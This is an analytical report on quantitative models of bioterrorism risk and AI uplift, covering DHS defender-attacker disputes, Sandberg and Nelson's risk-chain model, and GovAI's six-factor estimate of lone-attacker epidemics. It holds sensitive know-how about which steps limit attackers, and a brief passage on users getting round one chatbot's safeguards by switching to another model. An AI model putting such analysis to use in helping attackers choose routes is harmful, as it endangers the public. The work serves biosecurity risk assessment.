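Suppose the money needed to close route A could instead cut the chance of success on both routes by 60%, to 8% on A and 4% on B. The table gives expected deaths per attempt.

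| Defence | Attackers' choices fixed at 70% A, 30% B | Attackers take the more damaging route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Close route A | 300 | 1,000 |
| Cut success on both routes by 60% | 680 | 800 |

With fixed choices, closing A looks like the better purchase. Once attackers can respond, protecting both routes is better.

DHS objected to the National Academies committee's defender-attacker model because real terrorists do not know which plan would do the most damage. Even after a decade of modelling, the government could not always predict the consequences. A realistic version of the model would need estimates of what terrorists believe would happen, and DHS had no such data. The committee acknowledged that its model was very conservative, but considered it good management to prepare for the worst attack.

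That is reasonable for choosing defences, but it overestimates expected deaths because some attackers will choose badly or refuse to change their plans. The two columns are better read as a range, and where expected deaths fall within it depends on how many attackers switch.

The committee also told DHS to remove the stage for how often terrorists attack. Its decision tree therefore gives the damage from an attack, assuming one happens. An analyst who wants expected deaths per year has to estimate the number of attempts separately.

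### Brown and Cox against Ezell

The dispute continued in journals among several of the same people. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) answered Parnell and colleagues by pointing to more than 30 years of similar analysis in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine, though they accepted that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues argued, as described earlier, that probabilities for terrorists and earthquakes depend on the analyst's knowledge in the same way. Steve Bennett, a co-author of the 2010 paper, had managed the assessment for DHS, and Gerald Brown, on the other side of the dispute, had served on the review committee.

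Brown and Cox replied with an example about what attackers can learn. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect fully against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting either death toll to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect fully against B.

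But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. B has a 60% chance of working, and if it would not, the attacker tries A. Protecting only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker's research shifted the odds only slightly, protecting against B alone would still be better. The best defence therefore depends on how much attackers can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that seem possible and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case.

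They also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less dangerous. An attacker who could test both plans would find that neither works 28% of the time, and would then not attack. But this attacker would succeed the other 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who gambled on B. In this example, testing reduces the number of attacks but increases the number that succeed, so a modeller who assumed that AI helps attackers judge their plans would have to change both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

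Another of their examples uses made-up records of past attacks, in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%. The defender concludes that A is the greater danger. But elite attackers had succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers had succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Type B had the higher success rate in both groups, and its overall rate was lower only because elite attackers had mostly used A. If new defences against A pushed both groups towards B, each group would succeed about twice as often. Brown and Cox (2011), replying to Ezell, used this example to argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts do not.

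These examples prove that fixed probabilities can lead to the wrong defence. They do not show how often this happens, and Brown and Cox chose the numbers to produce that result. Ezell's side had no better evidence that the method works for terrorism, since a good record with industrial accidents is weak evidence that it works against attackers who adapt.

### What DHS changed

In October 2008 DHS promised in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. DHS said it had already corrected the repeated-attack formula for the 2008 edition and added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and harm to agriculture. It kept reporting relative risk, using a revised calculation that a committee member had helped develop. It also budgeted for work on decision models starting in fiscal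 year 2009.

Parnell and colleagues thought that no change in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's findings. They were probably right about the main objection, because DHS had postponed its work on attackers' decisions until after that edition.

Later official reviews, including the National Research Council's 2010 review discussed above, raised the same problem. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that intelligence assessments do not cover how adversaries interact with US plans and choices. This finding weakens DHS's argument that its intelligence analysts had already allowed for attackers who adapt.

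### Fixed motivation when AI changes what is feasible

Many bioattack models similarly fix the radicalization rate, the share of capable people who attempt an attack. If the analyst keeps that share constant while AI makes more people capable, the model leaves out anyone who turns to biological weapons because the weapons have become easier to make.

In the invented baseline used earlier, tripling the number of capable people raised expected deaths from 20 to 60 a year. If easier access also led some people who would have used bombs or guns to choose biology instead, and this doubled the share of capable people who try, expected deaths would be 120 a year. Part of that increase would replace deaths from other kinds of attack, so total deaths from terrorism would rise by less.

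The share of capable people who attempt an attack could also fall, because people who have only just become capable may be less committed than those who spent years acquiring the skills. A constant rate would then overestimate the number of attempts. DHS's point about beliefs also applies here. If people wrongly think that AI has made an attack easy, more may try, but more will fail.

Route switching also affects estimates of what AI safeguards achieve. Suppose one company's chatbot accounts for 40 of the expected deaths that AI adds each year, and the company blocks all dangerous help. An analyst who assumes that its users give up will estimate that the safeguard prevents all 40. If three-quarters of them get equally good help from another model, the safeguard prevents only 10.

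## Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain: many weak actors or a few strong ones

Making an attack easier can change who is likely to carry it out, as well as how many people try. A few states and large organisations could pay for a biological weapons programme, while far more individuals have some relevant training but little money or equipment. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to compare these groups. In their model, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator when an attack takes many steps, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

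### Power, steps and the likeliest perpetrator

In the model, an actor moves along a "risk chain" of N steps, which starts with the intention to attack and ends with the attack. Each actor has a level of power, x, which stands for anything that helps, such as money, skill and equipment.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, so the number of actors at power x is proportional to x^(−α). The larger α is, the faster actors thin out towards the top. They also assume that the chance of passing a step, p(x), is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of power. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply around some middle level and flattens out near one. The steps are independent once an actor's power is known, so the chance of passing all of them is p(x)^N. If actors at every level are equally likely to try, this gives:

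**Number of successful attackers at power x ∝ x^(−α) × p(x)^N**

As power rises, the first factor falls and the second grows. The most likely perpetrator has the power at which the product of the two factors peaks, and the exact position of that peak depends on the sigmoid. A convenient choice is p(x) = x²/(x² + d²), where x is the actor's power and d is the difficulty of the step, defined as the power at which an actor passes it half the time. An actor with half that power passes 20% of the time, one with twice that power 80%, and one with three times that power 90%.

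Consider actors with 1% more power. There are about α% fewer of them, but their chance of passing each step is about 2(1 − p)% higher, so their chance of passing all N steps is about 2N(1 − p)% higher. At the peak the loss and the gain are equal:

**2N(1 − p) = α, so p = 1 − α/(2N)**

If α is 2, actors with twice the power are a quarter as common. The most likely perpetrator then passes each step with probability 1 − 1/N and has power d√(N − 1). That power is 3d with ten steps, 2d with five, and d with two. With only one step, there is no peak in the middle, and the weakest actors are the most likely perpetrators.

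For example, actors at three times d are 36 times rarer than actors at half of d. If an attack takes one step, the stronger actors succeed only 4.5 times as often (90% against 20%), so most successful attackers are weak. If it takes ten steps, the stronger actors succeed 35% of the time and the weaker ones about once in ten million attempts, so the weaker actors' greater numbers could not plausibly make up the gap.

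The steps are independent for any one actor but correlated across the population, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled groups.

### The crossover with two kinds of actor

Suppose each of 10,000 weak actors has a 20% chance of passing each step, and each of 10 strong actors has an 80% chance. Every actor tries once. These invented figures give the following expected numbers of successful attacks.

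| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 49% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 3 | 80 | 5.1 | 94% |

Removing four steps takes weak actors from a minor part of the risk to nearly all of it. Each removed step multiplies the weak actors' successes by 5 but the strong actors' by only 1.25, because strong actors were already passing most steps.

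The crossover is the number of steps, N, at which the strong actors' higher success rate offsets the weak actors' greater numbers. Here the weak actors are 1,000 times as numerous and the strong are four times as likely to pass each step, so 4^N = 1,000 and N is almost exactly 5. With ten times as many weak actors, the crossover would move to between six and seven steps. If the weak actors instead passed each step 40% of the time, the strong would be only twice as likely to pass, and the crossover would move to ten steps. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of the gap in success at each step even more than an accurate count of weak actors. That gap is also what AI is most likely to change.

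### AI as fewer steps or as easier steps

New technology can let an attacker skip a step or make the step easier. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) treat making a step easier as a form of skipping it. They cite Sandberg and Nelson for the claim that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. They think ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps easier, though they call this a subjective judgement.

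In the model, halving the difficulty d of every step halves the power of the most likely perpetrator, whether the chain has two steps or ten. Removing a step lowers that power much more in a short chain than in a long one. Going from ten steps to nine lowers it only from 3d to about 2.8d, whereas going from two to one lowers it from d to the bottom of the scale.

A step that AI makes easier can still hold weak actors back more than strong ones. If AI doubled weak actors' chance of passing one step from 20% to 40% and left strong actors' chance at 80%, strong actors would be twice as likely to pass instead of four times as likely. Two such changes would shift the mix of attackers as much as removing one step. The claim that easier steps shorten the chain is therefore right when AI narrows the gap between weak and strong actors. But AI could also help everyone in proportion, or help experts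 most because they can spot its mistakes. The next table applies different kinds of help to the six-step case above.

| Change from AI | Weak actors' chance per step | Strong actors' chance per step | Weak successes | Strong successes | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0.64 | 2.6 | 20% |
| Two steps removed | 20% | 80% | 16 | 4.1 | 80% |
| Both chances up by a tenth | 22% | 88% | 1.1 | 4.6 | 20% |
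| Both chances up by five points | 25% | 85% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 39% |
| Only strong actors helped | 20% | 90% | 0.64 | 5.3 | 11% |

Removing steps always increases weak actors' share of the total risk. Making steps easier can raise that share, lower it or leave it unchanged, although total risk rises in every case. Under Sandberg and Nelson's sigmoid, if difficulty falls equally for everyone, weak actors' share rises because their chances of success always increase proportionally more. Experiments with novices and experts could test whether real AI help works this way.

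The evidence so far suggests that the steps will not all change together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can lower the expertise needed to cause harm, which allows more actors to do so. But some experts in the same report argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still stop most novices. If they are right, AI is removing the steps that depend on knowledge but leaving the physical ones, and the crossover depends on how many physical steps there are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed theoretical model or empirical analysis of how better access to information raises risk across the whole chain.

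### Walsh's paired scenarios

Walsh took the view that AI makes the existing steps easier. Each scenario has the same five steps with and without AI, because Walsh judged in June 2024 that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. The analyst then compares the two versions step by step.

At the first step, for instance, a fairly knowledgeable person working alone has to find information in a limited time. In one version the person has a search engine, and in the other a chatbot as well. The person might succeed in both versions, in neither, only with AI, or only without it. AI's contribution is the chance of succeeding only with AI minus the chance of succeeding only without it.

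Experiments can usually measure only that difference. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the chatbot and 30% succeed with it. The chatbot may have helped 10% and misled nobody, or it may have helped 25% and misled 15% who would otherwise have succeeded. A trial that gives the chatbot to one group and not to another can't distinguish these cases, although they differ in who becomes more dangerous.

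Walsh also rated an unskilled actor's chance of passing each step as high for the first (forming a plan), low for the next three, and medium for the last. Walsh offers these ratings only as one author's judgement. If they are right, help with the three middle steps matters more than help with planning. But the trial behind Walsh's simulation, described earlier, tested only written plans, even for those three steps.

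The simulation also had only one set of scores for people with the chatbot and one for people without it, so it could not show a shift between weak and strong actors. That would require a separate pair of scenarios for each class.

Tools for designing biological molecules are even harder to assess this way. They would help by reducing the number of rounds of designing, building and testing, but researchers often give the AI and traditional methods the same number of rounds, so their results do not show how many rounds AI saves. Walsh cites an antibody study in which machine learning gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional method. But the machine-learning method had taken more than a year to develop, and the traditional method could have gone through more rounds in that time. On a second, very similar task, the version of the machine-learning method that had done best on the first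 task did worst and failed to beat the traditional method.

Finally, Walsh assumed that a successful attack would kill the same number of people with or without AI, arguing that nobody had shown AI could produce a design that enough traditional engineering could not reach. This keeps the comparison manageable, but it means the estimated 1,200 extra deaths per scenario come entirely from a higher chance of success. The framework could also account for AI making attacks more damaging, but the analyst would need a second set of estimates, with even less evidence behind them.

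### When one step is much harder than the rest

In the calculations so far, every step is equally difficult. Sandberg and Nelson also considered unequal steps and found that the hardest step limits actors the most. Suppose that in the six-step example, five steps stay as they were, but weak actors pass the sixth only once in a million attempts and strong actors once in ten. Weak actors then account for about one success in 100,000.

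If AI removed all five ordinary steps, the weak actors' share would still be only 1%. If it removed only the hard step, the share would be 49%. Counting how many steps AI makes easier, as Qureshi and colleagues do, can therefore be misleading unless the analyst also knows which step is hardest.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the chain does contain such a step for newly engineered agents that could cause a global catastrophe. A developer would have to find out how the agent behaves outside the laboratory, which Montague thinks is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. The outcome depends mostly on the environment, for which the data do not exist, so Montague expects neither better biotechnology nor more capable AI to help much. Developers would also have to repeat the work each time they changed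 the design.

Montague concludes that only a well-funded actor who intends harm could succeed, which excludes lone individuals and accidents. Most states have easier ways to make war, so the remaining candidates are ideologically driven groups large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice. Montague therefore advises governments to put less effort into restricting access to biological tools and more into intelligence work to detect large secret programmes. Any group able to pass the hard step could get round the access restrictions.

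Montague presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, reading them as placing most of the danger with weak actors, but they reached that conclusion only for short chains. Montague also notes their warning that one much harder step might change the result. The essay is better understood as a claim about the real world that, if true, would put their model in its strong-actor case and lower the total risk. With α at 2 and the sigmoid used above, making a dominant step ten times harder cuts the number of successful attackers to about a tenth, because far fewer actors can pass it.

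Whether the claim is true depends on how large the difference in difficulty is and whether AI can reduce it. Montague gives no measurements for either. The argument that missing data limit even a very capable AI is a strong reason to doubt that AI could predict everything in advance, but it does not rule out AI reducing the number of tests.

The argument also covers only new agents. Montague accepts that known agents remain dangerous, though less so because health authorities would understand them from the start. An attacker using a known agent would not face the step the whole conclusion depends on, so the case against access controls is much weaker for known agents. A model that counts attacks killing thousands, as well as global catastrophes, has to include both new and known agents.

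Montague also argues that once attackers find an early step easy, more progress on that step cannot help them, while medical countermeasures can keep improving. In a decomposition model, the chance of passing a step cannot exceed one, but deaths per attack can continue to fall. This favours defenders in the long run, although attackers may gain first.

### States, groups or individuals

Sandberg and Nelson's model gives the likely source of an attack, which may differ from the source of most deaths. In the five-step example, an attack is equally likely to come from weak or strong actors. But if a strong actor's attack kills ten times as many people, strong actors cause 91% of expected deaths, and weak actors cause the majority only if the chain has three steps or fewer. If each strong actor is also a tenth as likely to try, this cancels the higher toll, and expected deaths are again evenly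 split at five steps.

Much of the disagreement about who is most dangerous is about these two ratios. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers states unlikely to carry out large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It notes that non-state actors, including individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, have repeatedly tried. If states are unwilling and the peak in Sandberg and Nelson's model lies among them, the most likely perpetrators are the strongest non-state actors, which is close to Montague's answer. Two of the three past cases that Walsh cites involved organised groups, which is consistent with this, but three cases are weak evidence about attacks on a scale that nobody has yet achieved.

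In a *Time* article, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who developed the 2020 model with Sandberg, argued that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and too little on states and terrorist groups. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, welcomed the article as a change from the usual warnings about home-made pandemics.

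None of these writers has the data to settle the question, but the model shows why it could be reasonable to focus on individuals when assessing AI, even if groups are more dangerous today. In the first table, going from six steps to four adds about 15 successes by weak actors and fewer than two by strong ones. Weak actors account for 91% of the increase, though they start with 20% of the risk. A company deciding how to restrict a chatbot needs to know the increase, while a government dividing its budget between threats also needs to know the total.

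The increase would be quite different if AI mainly helped experts, or if one hard step remained. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the risk from states, groups and individuals separately and adding the results, but few have done so. Righetti, for example, counts potential attackers by level of education but models only people acting alone. Righetti calls this one narrow pathway and leaves misuse by states to a separate analysis.

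## GovAI's six-factor model of lone attackers: the estimate without AI

A company that tests its AI models for biological capabilities might find that a model helps 10% more graduates complete a laboratory task. Righetti, at the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, built a six-factor model to convert such results into estimates of attacks and deaths. The conversion needs a baseline without AI, which Righetti puts at a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, or about one epidemic every 650 years.

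"Lone" here means one to five people who are not acting for a terrorist organisation or a state. The model covers attacks in which they make a pathogen that spreads from person to person and release it on purpose. Righetti counts the outbreak as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die within three years. None of the three past attacks that Walsh cites would qualify, because organised groups carried out two of them and the letters did not start a contagious outbreak. The model leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and weapons that do not spread, so its result is at best a lower bound on the total risk. Righetti chose this narrow case because few other weapons could kill more than 100,000 people. People acting alone are also among the least able to make such a pathogen today, which leaves AI more room to change the outcome.

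The model is a single product:

**Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization rate × escalation × deaths per epidemic**

The first four factors differ between three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The last two are the same for all three groups. The table gives the central values with their 90% intervals.

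| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Radicalization rate, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
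| Escalation to an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

Several of these values appear differently elsewhere in the same report. The choices made here come up under each factor.

### Counting the people

The head count starts from US education statistics. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16, although people of working age span about 45 graduating years, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and laboratory skills go out of date. About 60% of these PhD holders could afford the equipment. Multiplying by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world gives 2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5, or about 87,000 people. Righetti raised this to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished estimates. The same method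 gives about 23 million science graduates, and the model uses 20 million.

This factor is one of two where Righetti rates the available evidence as high, and its intervals are fairly narrow. The weakest part of the count is the adjustment for wealth. Past terrorists have tended to be young, and young people have less money, but graduates tend to be richer than average. Righetti found no data that separated the two effects and combined them by judgement.

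A bigger problem is that a degree is only a rough guide to skill. A software engineer and a biology graduate count as the same kind of attacker, while an experienced laboratory technician without a degree is grouped with the 200 million others. Righetti considered sorting people by wealth or initiative instead, but chose education because most of the literature on who could make a biological weapon discusses expertise.

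### Laboratory success and the perseverance curve

Laboratory success is the chance that someone who makes a serious attempt, with the right equipment and no interference from the police, produces a working virus. Some viruses are much harder to make than others, so Righetti used a single virus as the standard for this factor.

Experts disagree about this chance more than about almost anything else in the model. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online materials and courses. They disagree partly about how much of the skill people can learn only through hands-on practice, and how far newer laboratory methods have reduced the need for it.

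The chance also depends on how long someone keeps trying. Righetti models this with a perseverance curve, which gives the share of attackers still working after a given time. The curve starts with everyone who puts in at least a month, and half of those remaining drop out each time the total effort doubles. The share left after t months is therefore about 1/t, or roughly a third after three months, a sixth after six and a twelfth after a year. The 90% interval for the share left after a year is 2% to 30%.

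The curve is based partly on case studies. Of 13 past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. For 14 lone plots, mostly with explosives, the figures were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so the attackers might have continued for longer. But the records leave out people who gave up after a few weeks and were never noticed, which biases the figures upward. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. Those dropout rates follow the same general shape, though they are weak evidence about terrorists.

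Turning the perseverance curve into a success rate requires the chance of success at each level of effort. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. For science graduates, the median estimate of the chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The next table weights these estimates by the perseverance curve, assuming that nobody succeeds in under three months.

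| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | – | 0.97% |

This produces the 1% rate for science graduates. More than half of that rate comes from the one attacker in twelve who keeps going for a year. If the true share of these attackers were 30%, the top of its interval, they alone would contribute 2.1 percentage points, and the overall rate would more than double.

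The same method gives about 11% for biology PhDs, but Righetti settled on 20%. An earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices, so 20% is a compromise between two very different sets of opinions. The curve is the same for every group, although PhDs may persist longer because they have better reason to expect success.

Righetti also tried to check these opinions against error rates in other skilled work. If the procedure consists of 100 routine actions and an expert gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.98^100, or 13%. If it is instead treated as 14 complex steps with a surgeon's error rate of 3%, the chance is 65%. For novices, the results range from practically zero to 20% or more, depending on the comparison. All these figures depend on the assumptions that one mistake ruins the whole attempt and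 that mistakes are independent. Righetti calls the exercise a sanity check, but its results vary too widely to rule out much.

When Righetti made the estimates, no public experiment had tested novices at this kind of work. A later trial tested novices in a laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that generalist forecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. This weakens the case for preferring the expert panel's higher figures, though one trial cannot show whose estimates are better in general.

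The figure for the third group has the least support, since the survey and the error rates cover only PhDs and science graduates. Righetti gives it as 0.05% in the detailed table and 0.1% in the summary. The calculations below use 0.05%, but the choice hardly changes the results because so few people in this group are likely to try.

### Operational success, given success in the laboratory

Someone who could make a virus under ideal conditions might still fail outside them. Operational success covers everything else an attack requires, including setting up a place to work, avoiding arrest and releasing the virus. Separating it from laboratory success is useful because a trial in a well-equipped laboratory tests only laboratory success.

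The evidence comes from a wide range of crimes, most of which differ from this one in some important way:

| Comparison | Success rate | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who sought a biological weapon and obtained one | 10 of 48 (21%) | Records may miss failed attempts |
| Plots since 1945 to kill a US president that at least injured the target | 2 of 32 (6%) | Presidents have exceptional protection |
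| Sophisticated, high-value thefts | 18 of 23 (78%) | The thieves had more resources, and the sample favours successes |

From these and other comparisons, Righetti estimates a rate of about 20% for novices in general, with a range of 10–60%. But the model uses the rate for novices who have already succeeded in the laboratory. As in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled groups, those people are likely to be unusually able or persistent, which should also help them with the practical work and so raise their rate. If laboratory success were mostly luck, there would be no reason to adjust the estimate.

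Righetti therefore argues for raising the 20% to 50%. Yet the table below that argument gives 26% for science graduates and others, and the report's summary gives 33%. These two figures may describe the same distribution, since a log-normal distribution with an interval of 10–70% has a median of 26% and a mean of about 32%. The 50% is a different estimate, and an intermediate table seems to use something close to it, because its numbers of capable people in the three groups add up to 171,000, while the total printed below them is 89,000.

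The summary tables also mislabel this row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". That would mean two-thirds of PhDs fail but only a third of graduates do. In the paper's discussion, PhDs are less likely to fail than graduates, so the figures must be success rates.

The calculations below use 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups, because these values come closest to the simulated total. With these values, the model includes very little of the upward adjustment that Righetti argues for. Using 50% instead would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the next factor.

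### How many would try

Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month of serious effort to make a virus in order to cause mass death. Almost everyone interviewed agreed that this ambition is extremely rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, have simpler weapons available and do not want to kill their own supporters. But a few ideologies call for killing on this scale, and someone acting alone may have fewer supporters to worry about.

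To estimate this, Righetti compared several reference classes, which are sets of similar events with a known frequency. The table gives each class's frequency as a yearly rate per million people.

| Reference class | Rate per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who pursued biological weapons | 0.01 | Close to the true rate |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | Close to the true rate |
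| Public mass shootings in the US | 0.015 | At least ten times too high |
| Airline pilots who deliberately crashed | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
| People with extreme beliefs who act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Too low |
| Survey answers for science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Too high |

The estimate from beliefs is itself a small decomposition model, which starts with about 330,000 American adults whose beliefs an extremist could use to justify an epidemic. About 27,000 of them would hold the violent version, and a tiny fraction of those would act, giving roughly one attempt every ten years. Righetti measured some of these beliefs by the size of online forums, where many members are not serious. Righetti treats the estimate as too low because it leaves out people with no ideology.

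At the other end, two survey respondents answered one in a thousand. Applied to 150,000 biology PhDs, that rate would mean 150 attempts a year. Righetti gave the survey less weight than the other evidence, suspecting that some respondents had misread the question.

The appendix gives the correct figure for presidential plots, and the figure in the main text is more than thirty times too high. There were 32 recorded plots in the nearly 80 years after the Second World War, when the United States had an average of about 175 million adults. That is about 14 billion person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year), so the rate is 0.0023 plots per million person-years.

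This error could have affected the result. The model's rate for science graduates, 0.03, is roughly the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1, the two figures that Righetti considers most realistic. If the value was derived this way, correcting the error would lower it to about 0.005. The appendix ends with an even lower estimate of one attempt per billion people per year, or 0.001 per million. The upper bound of that estimate's 90% interval is 0.02, which is below the rate that the model uses for graduates.

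The value of 0.03 is also twice the rate of public mass shootings, although Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be at least ten times rarer than those shootings. The best defence of 0.03 is that most attempts never become public. Public records suggest about 0.3 US plots a year involving one well-known poison, but some experts told Righetti the true number was above 10. A similar gap for viruses would raise 0.001 to about 0.03.

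In the model, multiplying each group's size by its radicalization rate gives 0.045 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by science graduates and 2 by everyone else, or about 2.6 a year worldwide and nearly 80 in thirty years. A database of such cases lists 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. On the model's perseverance curve, two-thirds of the people behind the 80 attempts would have given up within three months, so most may have left no trace. But the baseline then depends mainly on attempts that nobody recorded. Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to secret information could produce better estimates.

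Even an accurate historical rate might not hold in the future. Terrorists copy one another, and jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Heavy news coverage of a dangerous virus could have a similar effect. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

Righetti sets the rate for biology PhDs at 0.3 per million, ten times the rate for science graduates. PhDs are more likely to think of this kind of attack, and their better chance of success gives them more reason to try. The suspect in the 2001 letter attacks was a government scientist, and most survey respondents agreed that PhDs were more likely to try. But none of the other reference classes has separate figures for PhDs, so the tenfold difference is a judgement based on plausible reasons and one case.

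### From a release to an epidemic

Escalation is the chance that a successful release kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti breaks it into a 40% chance that known designs can cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one of them, and an 80% chance that the outbreak spreads despite efforts to contain it. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%.

Righetti withholds most of the evidence for this factor as too sensitive to publish, but offers to share more with some decision-makers. This is reasonable, but outside readers cannot check a number that affects the result as directly as any other. The public evidence does not help much. Survey respondents were split over whether a suitable design exists, and some misunderstood the question, so Righetti gave the survey little weight.

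The lower bound of the 10–40% interval also looks too high. Righetti's figures imply a 40% chance that at least one known design would work and a 60% chance that none would. If none would, the chance of escalation would be close to zero for every attacker, which is below the interval. If one would, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, the top of the interval. The average of the two cases is still 16%, so expected deaths do not change.

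Escalation is also connected with laboratory success, because an attacker who chooses an easier virus may end up with one that is less likely to spread. Suppose half of attackers try an easy virus, which they manage to make 10% of the time and which causes an epidemic 10% of the time. The other half try a hard one, with chances of 1% and 50%. The chance of an epidemic per attempt is then 0.75%. Multiplying the average chance of making a virus (5.5%) by the average chance that it spreads (30%) gives 1.65%, more than twice as much. To avoid this error, the analyst has to estimate escalation for the viruses that attackers succeed in making, which are mostly the easy ones. Righetti considered modelling each virus separately but decided this would be too elaborate for the report and that the necessary details were too dangerous to discuss.

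Righetti estimates deaths per epidemic from studies of natural epidemics going back to 1600. Some of these studies measure deaths per year, so Righetti doubles their figures, assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. Most of the resulting averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and the model uses 2.5 million. Much of each average comes from a small chance of an enormous epidemic.

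There is plenty of data on natural epidemics, but no lone attacker has ever deliberately caused an epidemic. Attackers might choose a virus because it is easy to make, which would tend to lower the toll, or avoid the mildest viruses, which would raise it. The distribution of deaths is also slightly inconsistent with the previous factor, which counts an outbreak that kills 30,000 people as an epidemic, because it gives only a 5% chance of a toll below 100,000.

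### Multiplying the central values

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of people in each group who would succeed if everyone tried. For biology PhDs, that is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 = 19,500. Multiplying this number by the radicalization rate gives a close approximation of the yearly chance of a successful attack.

| Group | People who would succeed | Radicalization rate, per million per year | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Share of attacks |
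|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.59% | 76% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.16% | 20% |
| Others | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.03% | 3% |
| All | 97,500 | – | 0.77% | 100% |

The total probability of a successful attack is about 0.8% a year, or one attack every 130 years on average. Each successful attack has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year. (Righetti once calls this 0.15% the chance of an attack, but it is the chance of an epidemic.) At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths are about 3,800 a year.

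The lack of past attacks is consistent with this rate, which implies a 79% chance of none in thirty years.

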